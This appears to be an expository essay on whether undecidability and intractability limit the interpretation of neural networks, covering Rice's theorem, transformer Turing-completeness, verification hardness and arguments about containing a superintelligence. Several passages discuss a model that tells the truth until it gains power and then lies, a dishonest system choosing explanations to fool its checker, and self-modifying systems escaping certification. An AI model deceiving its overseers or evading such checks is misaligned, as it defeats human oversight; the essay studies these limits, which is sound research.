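# Whether Computational Limits Put a Ceiling on Interpreting Neural Networks, Including by the Networks Themselves

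## What a complete explanation would be, and the argument that none can be had

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers measure what happens inside a trained network and try to describe it in terms a person can follow. According to one argument from theoretical computer science, this work has a ceiling. In the 1930s mathematicians proved that no procedure can answer certain questions about computations, and later researchers found many more questions that procedures seem able to answer only by running for an impractically long time. A neural network is a program, and if those results cover networks, some questions about them are out of reach for any investigator, including another network or the network under study.

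How much of this is right depends on what an explanation has to provide. A network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a complete network can have just two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons, A = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is A − 2B.

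Those formulas describe the network completely, but most readers will not see at a glance what it does. Working through the four possible combinations of inputs takes a minute and shows that the output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. A network with 300 on-off inputs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a large language model also has billions of weights. Someone who has all the numbers can run the network on any input they choose, but may have no idea what it would do on the inputs they haven't tried, or why.

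### Kinds of explanation, and kinds of self-interpretation

People use the word "explanation" for at least three different things. One is a description that lets a person predict what the network will output. In this sense, "It outputs 1 when the inputs differ" is a perfect explanation of the little network.

Another kind of explanation gives the reason for a single output. For example, the network gave 0 because both inputs were on, and it would have given 1 if either had been off. Such an explanation is local, meaning that it holds for given inputs, while a global explanation holds for all possible inputs.

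The last is the mechanism. Neuron A counts the inputs that are on, neuron B responds only when both are on, and the output subtracts B twice to cancel the count. Predicting the outputs correctly does not determine the mechanism, because different networks can produce the same outputs. For example, a second network with neurons C = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and D = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and output C + D agrees with the first on all four inputs, but no neuron in it counts the inputs that are on. A behavioural property, such as "outputs 1 when the inputs differ", depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so "contains a neuron that counts" is not one. Researchers who look for mechanisms use "circuit" for a part of the network that produces a given behaviour, and they call an explanation faithful when it matches what the network actually computes.

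Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, hold that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the whole computation that produced it, or something equivalent. They summarize this as "I did it, because of how I did it". Anything shorter is a simplification, and several simplifications will usually fit the same decision, so the explainer has to choose among them. By this strict standard, a complete explanation of a network's output is easy to get, since a printout of every multiplication would qualify. People want something else from an explanation, which suggests that any ceiling is on what they can find out from a correct description, not on whether they can have one.

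Self-interpretation means using a model, or a copy of it, to describe or explain its own internal workings. A model can describe itself in words, as when a user asks a chatbot how it added two numbers. The chatbot runs no experiments on itself, and its answer may reflect what people have written about arithmetic more than what happened inside it. Researchers can also train a copy of the model to take in activations, the intermediate numbers the original produces as it runs, and put their content into sentences. Or a model can work as an interpretability researcher, in which case it gets its own weights as files, writes code, runs experiments on the network and reports the results. It could study a different model in the same way.

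Brcic and Yampolskiy also see a strategic disadvantage in letting a system explain its own decisions. A dishonest system can choose the decision and the explanation together, so that the pair looks good to whoever checks. If a separate explainer examines the system, the system has to anticipate that explainer as well. Their theorem to this effect has only a proof sketch, but the concern doesn't depend on much formal theory.

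### Computability and complexity, briefly

An algorithm is a procedure that a machine can follow step by step without judgement. Alan Turing gave the idea a precise form in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A fixed table determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Turing machines can carry out any computation that a known computer can, and mathematicians take them to capture what is computable in principle. Turing also described a universal machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine.

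A yes-or-no question about a whole family of cases is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer in every case, and undecidable if none does. Turing's example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No algorithm gets this right for all programs. Neil Immerman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, describes a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether it would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby showed that the program runs forever. Undecidability therefore rules out a single method for all programs without putting any particular program beyond understanding. Immerman adds that compilers and other tools routinely analyse most of the programs people write.

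Most questions of practical interest are decidable, and the issue is how long they take to answer. Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and P is the class of problems that have such an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of Euclid's method for checking whether two whole numbers share a factor, which takes a number of steps proportional to their number of digits. By contrast, the steps needed to factor a number by trying divisors one after another grow exponentially with its number of digits. Immerman estimates that a problem needing 17n steps can be solved in a minute at size one billion, while a problem needing 2ⁿ steps is infeasible for some instances of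 size 100.

The standard measure of an algorithm's running time is the worst case, the longest time it takes on any input of a given size. A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but is believed to need more than polynomial time in the worst case. An intractable problem may therefore be hard only on some instances and easy on typical ones.

Three more classes come up whenever researchers ask how hard it is to explain a network, and questions about networks with on-off inputs introduce them conveniently.

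- NP contains the problems in which a "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a computer check the claim quickly, however hard the evidence was to find. "Is there an input on which this network outputs 1?" belongs here. Anyone who holds such an input can run the network and see.
- coNP is the mirror image, in which a "no" has a certificate. "Does the network output 0 on every input?" is an example. One bad input refutes the claim, but there is no obvious short proof that no bad input exists.
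- Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains questions of the form "there is a choice such that for all inputs". For instance: are there ten neurons such that, for all inputs, the network gives the same output with every other neuron switched off? Suppose someone names the ten. Checking them still means checking a claim about every input, which is a coNP question in its own right.

Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) shows the same jump with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Listing k points with no links among them proves that the graph has such a set, but proving that k is the largest possible size also requires ruling out every larger set, which the list doesn't help with.

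A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then solve A too, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. In 1971, Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability is NP-complete, the first problem for which this was proved. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. To prove that a question about networks is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce satisfiability to it, by translating each formula into a network so that the answer about the network determines whether the formula is satisfiable. The networks in such a proof are constructed for the purpose, not trained on data.

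Nearly all the hardness results of this sort assume that P and NP are different, though undecidability results do not. The assumption is central because, by a theorem Katz gives, every class in the polynomial hierarchy, including Σ₂ᵖ, would equal P if P equalled NP. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that the classes differ and does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks a proof "is not far", after a week in which OpenAI and Anthropic both proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

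Who is right may matter less for interpretability than one would think. A proof that P differs from NP would show that problems now believed to be intractable are intractable, but only in the worst case. Fortnow himself points out that P could differ from NP while existing software and neural networks go on handling the problems people care about. Satisfiability solvers already handle many instances with millions of variables, though they fail on certain small ones.

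### The ceiling argument

With these terms in hand, the pessimistic case comes down to four premises.

1. The content premise: to explain a network completely is to be able to answer every question of a stated kind about its behaviour.
2. The hardness premise: no procedure, or no feasible one, answers those questions for every network.
3. The transfer premise: the networks people actually train are no easier than the general case.
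4. The no-help premise: letting the model take part in its own interpretation does not lift the limit.

It follows that interpretation of a trained model must stop short of complete explanation, whoever does the interpreting. Call this the ceiling argument.

Noetic Engines, a Substack newsletter, published a short and forceful popular version of the argument. It disputes the suggestion by AI executives, including the head of Anthropic, that interpretability could become an "MRI for AI". The content premise appears as a demand for "a complete accounting of all its future behaviours". The essay bases hardness on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure decides any non-trivial behavioural property of programs. It bases transfer on the claim that large networks are "capable of universal computation", so they can in effect run any program and the theorem covers them. The no-help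 premise is only implied. The essay dismisses "clever feature extraction" and other tools of human researchers, but never considers a model that interprets itself.

That last premise is easy to establish for undecidable questions. A model running on a computer is an algorithm, so it can't decide a question that no algorithm can decide, whether about itself or anything else. The premise is less clearly true for intractable questions. An NP problem is hard to solve but its solutions are easy to check, so a helper who already had the certificate would spare everyone else the search.

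The essay's weak step is its move from "a general decision procedure is impossible" to the claim that programs are, in general, "impossible to understand completely". These are different statements, and the Fermat program is well understood even though the halting problem is undecidable. To get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one trained network, the argument needs a reason to think that this network is among the programs that can't be completely understood. The only reason it gives is universality. The essay introduces universality as a condition ("If a model is capable...") and never shows that real networks meet it, yet it concludes that full transparency is provably impossible. A universal machine in Turing's sense has an unlimited tape, and nobody has built such a machine.

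These objections don't undermine the essay's practical advice, which a reader could accept while rejecting the theorem's role entirely. The essay points out that engineers build safe aircraft without proving every property of turbulent air, and argues that partial insight into a network, such as a detector for attempts to get round its safeguards, is likewise worth having. It calls for more funding for such research and for the results to inform binding safety rules, not replace them.

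Versions of the argument differ in the theorem they use and in what they require of a complete explanation. Those based on intractability reach a weaker conclusion than those based on undecidability, since the answers can be computed but would take too long. However, they apply to finite networks without assuming unlimited memory. If a complete explanation only had to give the reasons for outputs the network has already produced, Rice's theorem would not apply. Other versions base the limit on the length of an accurate explanation, or on the idea of a system that contains a full account of itself.

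### Too little evidence is a different problem

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, reaches an equally bleak conclusion in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, through an argument that is easily mistaken for this one. Arvan points out that a language model might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date fits both possibilities. The date has passed, but any later one would work as well. Since tests cover only a tiny part of the situations a model might encounter, Arvan concludes that no research can show whether a model is safe until it misbehaves.

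Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that finite evidence is consistent with many hypotheses. It does not depend on how hard anything is to compute. Suppose a tester tries three of the four input combinations on the earlier network with output A − 2B, leaving out the one with both inputs on. The results fit both "1 when the inputs differ" and "1 when at least one input is on", and changing the weight −2 to −1 gives a network that follows the second rule. No amount of computing power would let the tester choose between the rules from these results alone, but testing the fourth combination or inspecting the weights would.

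Arvan underrates this inspection of the weights. He argues that studying a model's inner workings, like testing its behaviour, provides evidence from only a small subset of scenarios. But the weights, together with the procedure for running the network, determine its output on every input, including those nobody has tried. A truthful model and one that will start lying at midnight therefore differ somewhere in their weights. Arvan also mistakenly describes the possible prompts as uncountable. A prompt is a finite string of symbols, so there are countably many, and a model with a maximum prompt length has a finite, though enormous, number of them. His warning that a model may later learn new things is stronger, because an inspection covers only the weights that existed at the time.

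In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy separate the two problems by sorting impossibility results by mechanism. Rice's theorem falls under deduction, which covers the limits on what anyone can establish with certainty. Polynomial and exponential time fall under intractability, and the problem of finite evidence falls under induction. They list two well-known claims, that advanced AI is unexplainable and that it is incomprehensible, as not proven, and note that both depend on treating an explanation as a proof.

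In practice, the two problems can arise together. A researcher who has the weights could in principle determine what the network does on every input, and so avoid Arvan's difficulty. But if that computation would take longer than the age of the universe, the researcher will follow the usual practice of running a sample of inputs and observing the activations. The evidence is then finite again, and a rule that holds on the whole sample may fail on the next input.

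## Undecidability: what Rice's theorem says about neural networks

The boldest versions of the ceiling argument base the hardness premise on Rice's theorem. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines once the halting problem is known to be undecidable, and the details of the proof determine which networks the theorem covers.

### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

Suppose someone had written a program called HALTS that takes the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether P would stop on x. They could then easily write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of a program P and uses HALTS to check whether P would stop when given its own text as input. CONTRARY loops forever if P would stop, and stops at once otherwise.

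If CONTRARY stops when run on its own text, HALTS must have output "no", which is wrong. If it runs forever, HALTS must have output "yes", which is also wrong. This contradicts the assumption that HALTS is right about every program, so HALTS cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't.

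Suppose a program called LEAKS could tell whether any given program reveals a certain password on at least one input. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, one would write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x without showing any output, and then prints the password. Q would print the password only if P stops on x, so running LEAKS on Q would settle whether P stops. Nobody would have to run Q itself, which might take forever. Since this would work for any P and x, LEAKS would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so LEAKS can't exist.

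The same argument works for every other non-trivial behavioural property. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can run the argument for the opposite property, since a method that decides one also decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program G has it. Let Q be a program that runs P on x and then runs G on Q's own input. If P stops on x, Q gives the same outputs as G and so has the property. If P runs forever, Q gives no outputs, like the looping program, and so lacks it. A method for deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

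Q and G have the same outputs but different code, so the argument fails for properties of the code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of a Turing machine having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting them.

Rice's theorem also allows partial answers. Someone who suspects a leak can run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. This search will eventually find a leak if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. A cautious checker could clear a program only after finding a proof that the password never appears, and reject all others, including some harmless ones. But nobody can write a checker that always finishes and is always right.

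### Which networks are Turing-complete

The proof needs a program Q for every choice of P, so it applies to neural networks only if they can carry out any computation a program can. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some system in the class carries out the same computation. The two-neuron network that computes A − 2B is far more limited than a Turing machine. It stops after a few additions and multiplications, whereas a Turing machine may run for any number of steps and use any length of tape. Every proof that networks are Turing-complete therefore lets something grow without limit.

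In older results, the unbounded resource is the precision of the numbers. A recurrent network feeds its neurons' values back in at the next step, so it can run for any number of steps. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that such networks are Turing-complete if the values can be arbitrary fractions. The network stores the Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. For example, a tape with the symbols 3, 1, 4 could become 0.314. To put a 7 in front, the network divides by 10 and adds 0.7, which gives 0.7314. Each additional cell needs another digit, so the required precision grows in proportion to the amount of tape in use, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits, enough for about seven cells in this example.

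Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce the next token, which then joins the sequence. Before it answers, a model may write many intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, which it can use as working memory. An influential 2021 proof that transformers are Turing-complete required numbers of growing precision. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), later constructions reduced the required precision to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, and then to a constant number of bits.

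*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any given Turing machine. In the construction, the context window, the recent tokens that the model can read, takes the place of the tape. Each token records a tape symbol and a machine state. At every step the network reads the symbol in the oldest token and the current state, applies the machine's rule, and writes a new token, while the oldest drops out of the window. The tape's contents cycle through the window this way, so a computation of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens. The network can stay the same size because the machine's rules, which its weights hold, have a fixed size.

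However, the window has to be as long as the tape. Li and Wang prove that, up to a constant factor, a window of length s gives such networks the same power as Turing machines with s cells of memory. A model with a fixed-length window therefore has a fixed amount of memory and is not Turing-complete.

Lengthening the window in this construction also requires adjusting how the network encodes token positions, though an explicit formula gives the adjustment. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete if the entire network stays fixed and only the input and the chain of thought grow. Such a transformer can't even add up arbitrarily long rows of ones. Rounding makes its position codes repeat and reduces some of its attention to exactly zero, so beyond some length it fails to tell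 different inputs apart.

Even with unlimited precision, changing one token early in an input of length n shifts the output of an L-layer transformer at the final position by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which shrinks towards zero as the input grows. If the network has to prefer the right token by some fixed margin, it therefore fails on long enough inputs. But Qiao and colleagues also show that finite-precision transformers become Turing-complete when combined with an external memory that can grow and some simple tools.

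All the positive results show only that suitable weights exist. The proofs use hand-chosen weights, and nothing in them suggests that training produces a network that runs arbitrary programs. Qiao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a random training procedure will with probability one produce a transformer that is not Turing-complete, even with unlimited precision.

### Reverse engineering as finding the smallest repair

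*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes a precise definition of understanding a circuit in the brain. It starts from the idea that whoever understands a radio can fix it. Its systems consist of connected nodes, each of which stores one symbol and updates it at every time step, using its own symbol, its neighbours' symbols and the outside input. An intervention changes what one node computes at one time step. To reverse engineer a system is to produce a program of at most M bits that takes any goal from an agreed list and returns the smallest set of interventions that achieves it, or reports that no set of the permitted size does. The length limit is meant to exclude a giant table of all possible interventions and their effects.

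This is a demanding form of the content premise because it requires answers about how the system would behave after changes to its parts. Whether an algorithm can always provide those answers depends on the alphabet, the set of symbols a node can store. If the alphabet is finite, the system is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, and the problem is decidable. If the alphabet is infinite, such as the set of all fractions, these systems can simulate Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, and no algorithm can reverse engineer every such system.

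The proof needs only the case where a system already behaves as desired, so the smallest repair is no repair. A program that always found the smallest repair could therefore be used to determine whether a system has the desired behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out. The result holds even when M, the limit on length, is infinite.

Gurushankar and Grover prove two related results for systems with an infinite alphabet. No algorithm can tell, for every such system, whether its outputs stay within a fixed factor of a target function. Nor can any algorithm tell, for every such system and node, whether the node ever becomes active. The second result is more striking for interpretability, because researchers ask this kind of question about individual neurons and because the answer depends on more than the system's behaviour. Two systems can have the same outputs but differ in whether some inner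 node is ever active.

Particular systems can still be easy. In a square grid of N × N nodes that passes a message along its diagonal, intervening on a line of nodes that connects the diagonal to another node makes the message come out there instead. A program can find this line with memory proportional only to log N. In the network of a fast Fourier transform, a standard method in signal processing, the goal is to change a chosen set of outputs and no others. A program steps back from one of those outputs to the node that feeds exactly that set, if there is one, and confirms the repair with a single test. In the brain's reward network, which is involved in addiction, the obstacle is missing data, since nobody knows which functions the nodes compute.

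The authors themselves see no natural reason to look for minimal interventions in artificial networks. In a brain, each one may require surgery.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021), the version of the argument that attracted the press, argues that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, is impossible in principle. The argument follows the password proof, with harm to people in place of the password. A program that runs P and then does something harmful is harmful if and only if P stops. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal Turing machine can run, so predicting it would mean predicting arbitrary programs. IMDEA Networks, an author's institute, went further and announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial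 Intelligence* that the team had shown such a system could not be controlled.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that engineers can still understand the particular programs they build despite Rice's theorem. The Fermat program illustrates the same point for halting. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. In response to the concern that a machine might run any program, CSER proposes designing it not to do so.

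This is right about Rice's theorem, but it gives too little weight to the assumption about universal programs. A program that runs whatever program appears in its input can be short, and its users may fully understand how it works. Yet whether it stops on a given input is undecidable, because the inputs include all programs. So for some individual programs, no procedure can answer every question of this kind. The same is true of some individual transformers if the context window can grow without limit, because, as Li and Wang note, one network can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program.

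Under the content premise, a universal program has no complete explanation, even if an engineer can describe its mechanism on one page. I think this is at least as strong a reason to doubt the premise as to doubt that explanation is possible.

 

A coding assistant that runs whatever scripts its users supply is close to being such a program. Avoiding the problem by design would therefore limit what the assistant can do, though only slightly if a time limit on every script is enough.

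*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises a different objection, that containment may not be a behavioural property. A program could write a secret into its working memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could read the secret. Speed also matters to intelligence. Fox imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year over every reply, which few people would call intelligent, and a self-driving bus that has less than a second to choose between three bad options. Rice's theorem does not apply to traits that depend on running time or memory, so Fox considers it an open question whether containment and intelligence are decidable.

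The objection narrows the theorem's reach, but as Fox acknowledges, a trait that falls outside Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. Speed is one example. For any program P, one can write another that, given an input of length n, runs P for n steps, then stops if P is still running and loops forever if P has finished. This new program halts promptly on every input exactly when P never halts, so no algorithm can check promptness in general. Gurushankar and Grover's question about active nodes is also undecidable without being behavioural. The content premise, however, is about behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies directly to the questions it raises, provided that the networks are Turing-complete.

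### Networks that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) considers a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output given the input that led to it. The paper proves that no algorithm can tell for every AI model whether the judge would approve all its outputs. It also notes that a feed-forward network, in which information passes once from input to output, performs a fixed number of operations and always halts. If such a network's input has L bits, the question is decidable, because one can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and submit every output to the judge.

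That helps little in practice, even for a small model. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens, which is tiny by current standards, has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs of full length. If every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10²⁰ inputs a second, then after 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, they would have tested about 10¹¹⁸ inputs.

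Whether a language model will ever stop writing is decidable even if its output can be arbitrarily long, provided it always picks the most likely next token. Each step then depends only on the tokens in its context window. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows, so if the model is still writing after slightly more steps than that, some window must have occurred twice and the output will repeat forever. Running the model for that many steps therefore determines whether it will ever stop.

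Any computer with M bits of memory is in the same position, since it has 2ᴹ possible states. The obstacle to checking it is time rather than memory, because a checker with about twice the memory can run a copy of the machine and count its steps up to 2ᴹ. Melo and colleagues suggest instead that checking such a computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking by one bigger still.

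Enumeration is the crudest way to answer a decidable question, and a much faster one may exist. The prospects of finding one for neural networks are mixed, because many questions about their outputs are NP-hard.

Melo and colleagues propose to avoid checking arbitrary models by building systems from parts with proven properties and combining the parts only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a final step that forces a classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees that it never reports a probability above 1. Their more ambitious design puts the judge inside the system. When the judge rejects the network's output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts, so the system only returns answers the judge accepts, whatever network it contains.

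This guarantee settles one behavioural question for every input, but it neither requires nor provides any understanding of the network behind the filter. A system can therefore be made safe without being explained. The guarantee does require someone to write a judge that captures what people want, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main difficulty in practice.

The filter works only if the network halts, because otherwise the judge has nothing to inspect. A chatbot normally stops when it produces a special end token, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one, so developers limit the number of tokens. An agent, which calls a model repeatedly and acts on the results, adds an outer loop that also needs a limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state.

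### Agents, growing memory and the class of all finite hardware

Undecidability is most plausibly relevant in practice to agents. An agent can save notes to files and reread them, so the context window no longer limits its memory, and Qiao and colleagues need this kind of growing external memory to make transformers Turing-complete. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents by treating the history of an interaction as the output of a program that takes the task and any random events as inputs. Every non-trivial property of an agent's interactive behaviour is then undecidable. A real agent's storage is finite, so strictly speaking the questions about it are decidable, but a terabyte of storage has about 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible states, and the agent may be able to rent more storage.

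Two papers from 2026 build on such results to argue that a safety certificate cannot have every desirable property. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) considers procedures that certify AI systems as aligned, meaning that the systems reliably pursue the intended objectives. Such a procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, general if it covers all inputs and rejects no aligned system, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties, but not all three. Exhaustive methods are not tractable, checks on a limited range of inputs are not general, and scoring a model with a learned measure of human approval is not sound.

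The computational part of the argument holds up. A procedure that is both sound and general must solve an NP-hard problem for feed-forward networks and an undecidable one for Turing-complete transformers. But two conditions of the full theorem contradict each other. One requires that alignment depend only on the function a network computes, and the other requires that some networks that compute the same function differ in alignment. Much of Agarwal's evidence for such pairs comes from networks that agree on their training data but behave differently elsewhere, so they do not compute the same function.

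Another step assumes that a fast procedure can only test a finite sample of inputs. This is Arvan's problem of too little evidence again, but the procedure can also read all the weights.

Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar trilemma by another route and uses it against Melo and colleagues' appeal to finite machines. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations among them, such as computers and the links between them. A first-order sentence, such as "every computer has a link to some other computer", describes a structure using these relations and phrases like "every object" and "there is an object". A program can check whether such a sentence is true in a given finite structure by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether it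 is true in all finite structures.

The proof is another reduction from halting. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes the complete record of a run that halts. The objects are moments and tape cells, and the relations give the machine's state, head position and the contents of each cell at each moment. The sentence requires that the record start correctly, that every moment follow from the one before by the machine's rules, and that the machine halt at some point. If the machine halts, its record is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If it runs forever, no such structure exists, so the negation of the sentence is true in all finite structures. An algorithm that recognised the sentences true in all finite structures would therefore decide halting.

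Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as possible hardware configurations. On this reading, Melo and colleagues can check a system on one given machine, but no algorithm can, in general, provide a guarantee that covers every machine it might later run on. Even checking the system on a single machine may be intractable in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which has a finite number of positions and a correct move in each, but too many positions for anyone to work through.

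The word "all" makes the problem infinite again, even though each system's memory is finite. But setting a maximum size, even one as large as all the hardware on Earth, makes the question decidable. Without a maximum, no computable rule can determine, for every program, how much memory is enough to test it with. Such a rule would let us decide whether any program halts, by running it with that much memory until it stopped, ran out of space or repeated an earlier state. A system that behaves well with one gigabyte of memory may behave differently with two, and ruling this out requires analyzing the particular system, because no general method exists.

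Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that modify themselves, representing each modification as a step from one program to the next. For suitable properties and rules of modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether a modification will keep a safe program safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after a modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. On this view, appointing a second AI as supervisor would not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would need its own supervisor.

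These conclusions go further than the theorem. Suppose that Melo and colleagues' filter checks a self-modifying system's outputs before they reach the outside world, with a time limit on each answer, and that the system can't modify the filter. Then every output has to pass the filter, however much the system changes. Alternatively, the system could adopt only modifications that come with a proof that the property will survive. The proof checker can be short and simple, and doesn't have to be as capable as the system that found the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such measures are available but counts them as sacrifices, since each gives up some freedom to self-modify, some speed or some exactness. Many engineers would consider those sacrifices reasonable.

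## Intractability: questions about what a network will output

Trying every input answers any question about a finite network's behaviour, but usually takes far too long. If P and NP differ, no method is fast for every network. The proof is a reduction that uses only neurons like those in the two-neuron examples.

### A network built from a formula

The reduction starts from a restricted version of satisfiability, which is also NP-complete. A formula is a list of clauses that all have to hold, and each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write ReLU(z) for max(0, z). (Researchers also use "ReLU" for a neuron that ends with this step.) The neuron

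F = ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

starts from 1 and subtracts 1 for each alternative that holds. If none holds, which happens only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, then F is 1. If at least one holds, the total is zero or negative and F is 0. So F is 1 exactly when the clause fails.

Each of the formula's m clauses gets its own neuron, and the network's output is ReLU(1 − (F₁ + … + Fₘ)). A single failed clause makes the output 0, so the output is 1 exactly when every clause holds. The network therefore outputs 1 on some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable. It needs only m + 1 neurons, so the translation is fast, and deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Deciding whether it outputs 0 on every input is coNP-complete.

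Such a network with 300 inputs and 1,200 clauses has 1,201 neurons, and anyone can label them all. Neuron 17, for example, signals that clause 17 fails. These labels describe the mechanism completely and faithfully, but they don't show whether the output is ever 1. A defender of the content premise can reply that this is the question that matters if a 1 stands for a dangerous action. That seems right, but the ceiling here is on predicting the network rather than on understanding its mechanism.

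### Real-valued inputs and verification

Most networks take inputs such as distances or brightness levels, which can lie anywhere in a range, and the construction above fails for such inputs. If every input is ½, each alternative in each clause also counts for ½, so every clause neuron computes ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 0 and the network outputs 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The proof needs an extra part that rules out values between 0 and 1.

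The basic question in network verification is whether some input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the original result, arguing that this question is NP-complete. Its proof added two neurons per input to keep the values close to 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these neurons fail to do this, since the condition on them allows every value between 0 and 1, including ½. The repaired proof uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. For x between 0 and 1, this distance reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. The proof adds up the distances for all n inputs and subtracts the clause failures in the encoded formula. The result can equal n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails.

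The repaired network has a single hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output), so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also prove that it stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is one of three values, such as −1, 0 and 1, so the hardness doesn't require finely tuned weights.

Sälzer and Lange also fill a gap in the other half of the original proof, that the question belongs to NP. An input that meets the conditions can serve as a certificate only if it is short, but a real number can have endlessly many digits, and nobody had shown that a short input would always do. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list stating which ReLUs are active (passing on a positive total) and which give zero. Once the list is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods can solve in polynomial time. Verification is therefore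 easy for networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs, because a computer can go through all the possible lists, of which there are 2ʳ for r ReLUs.

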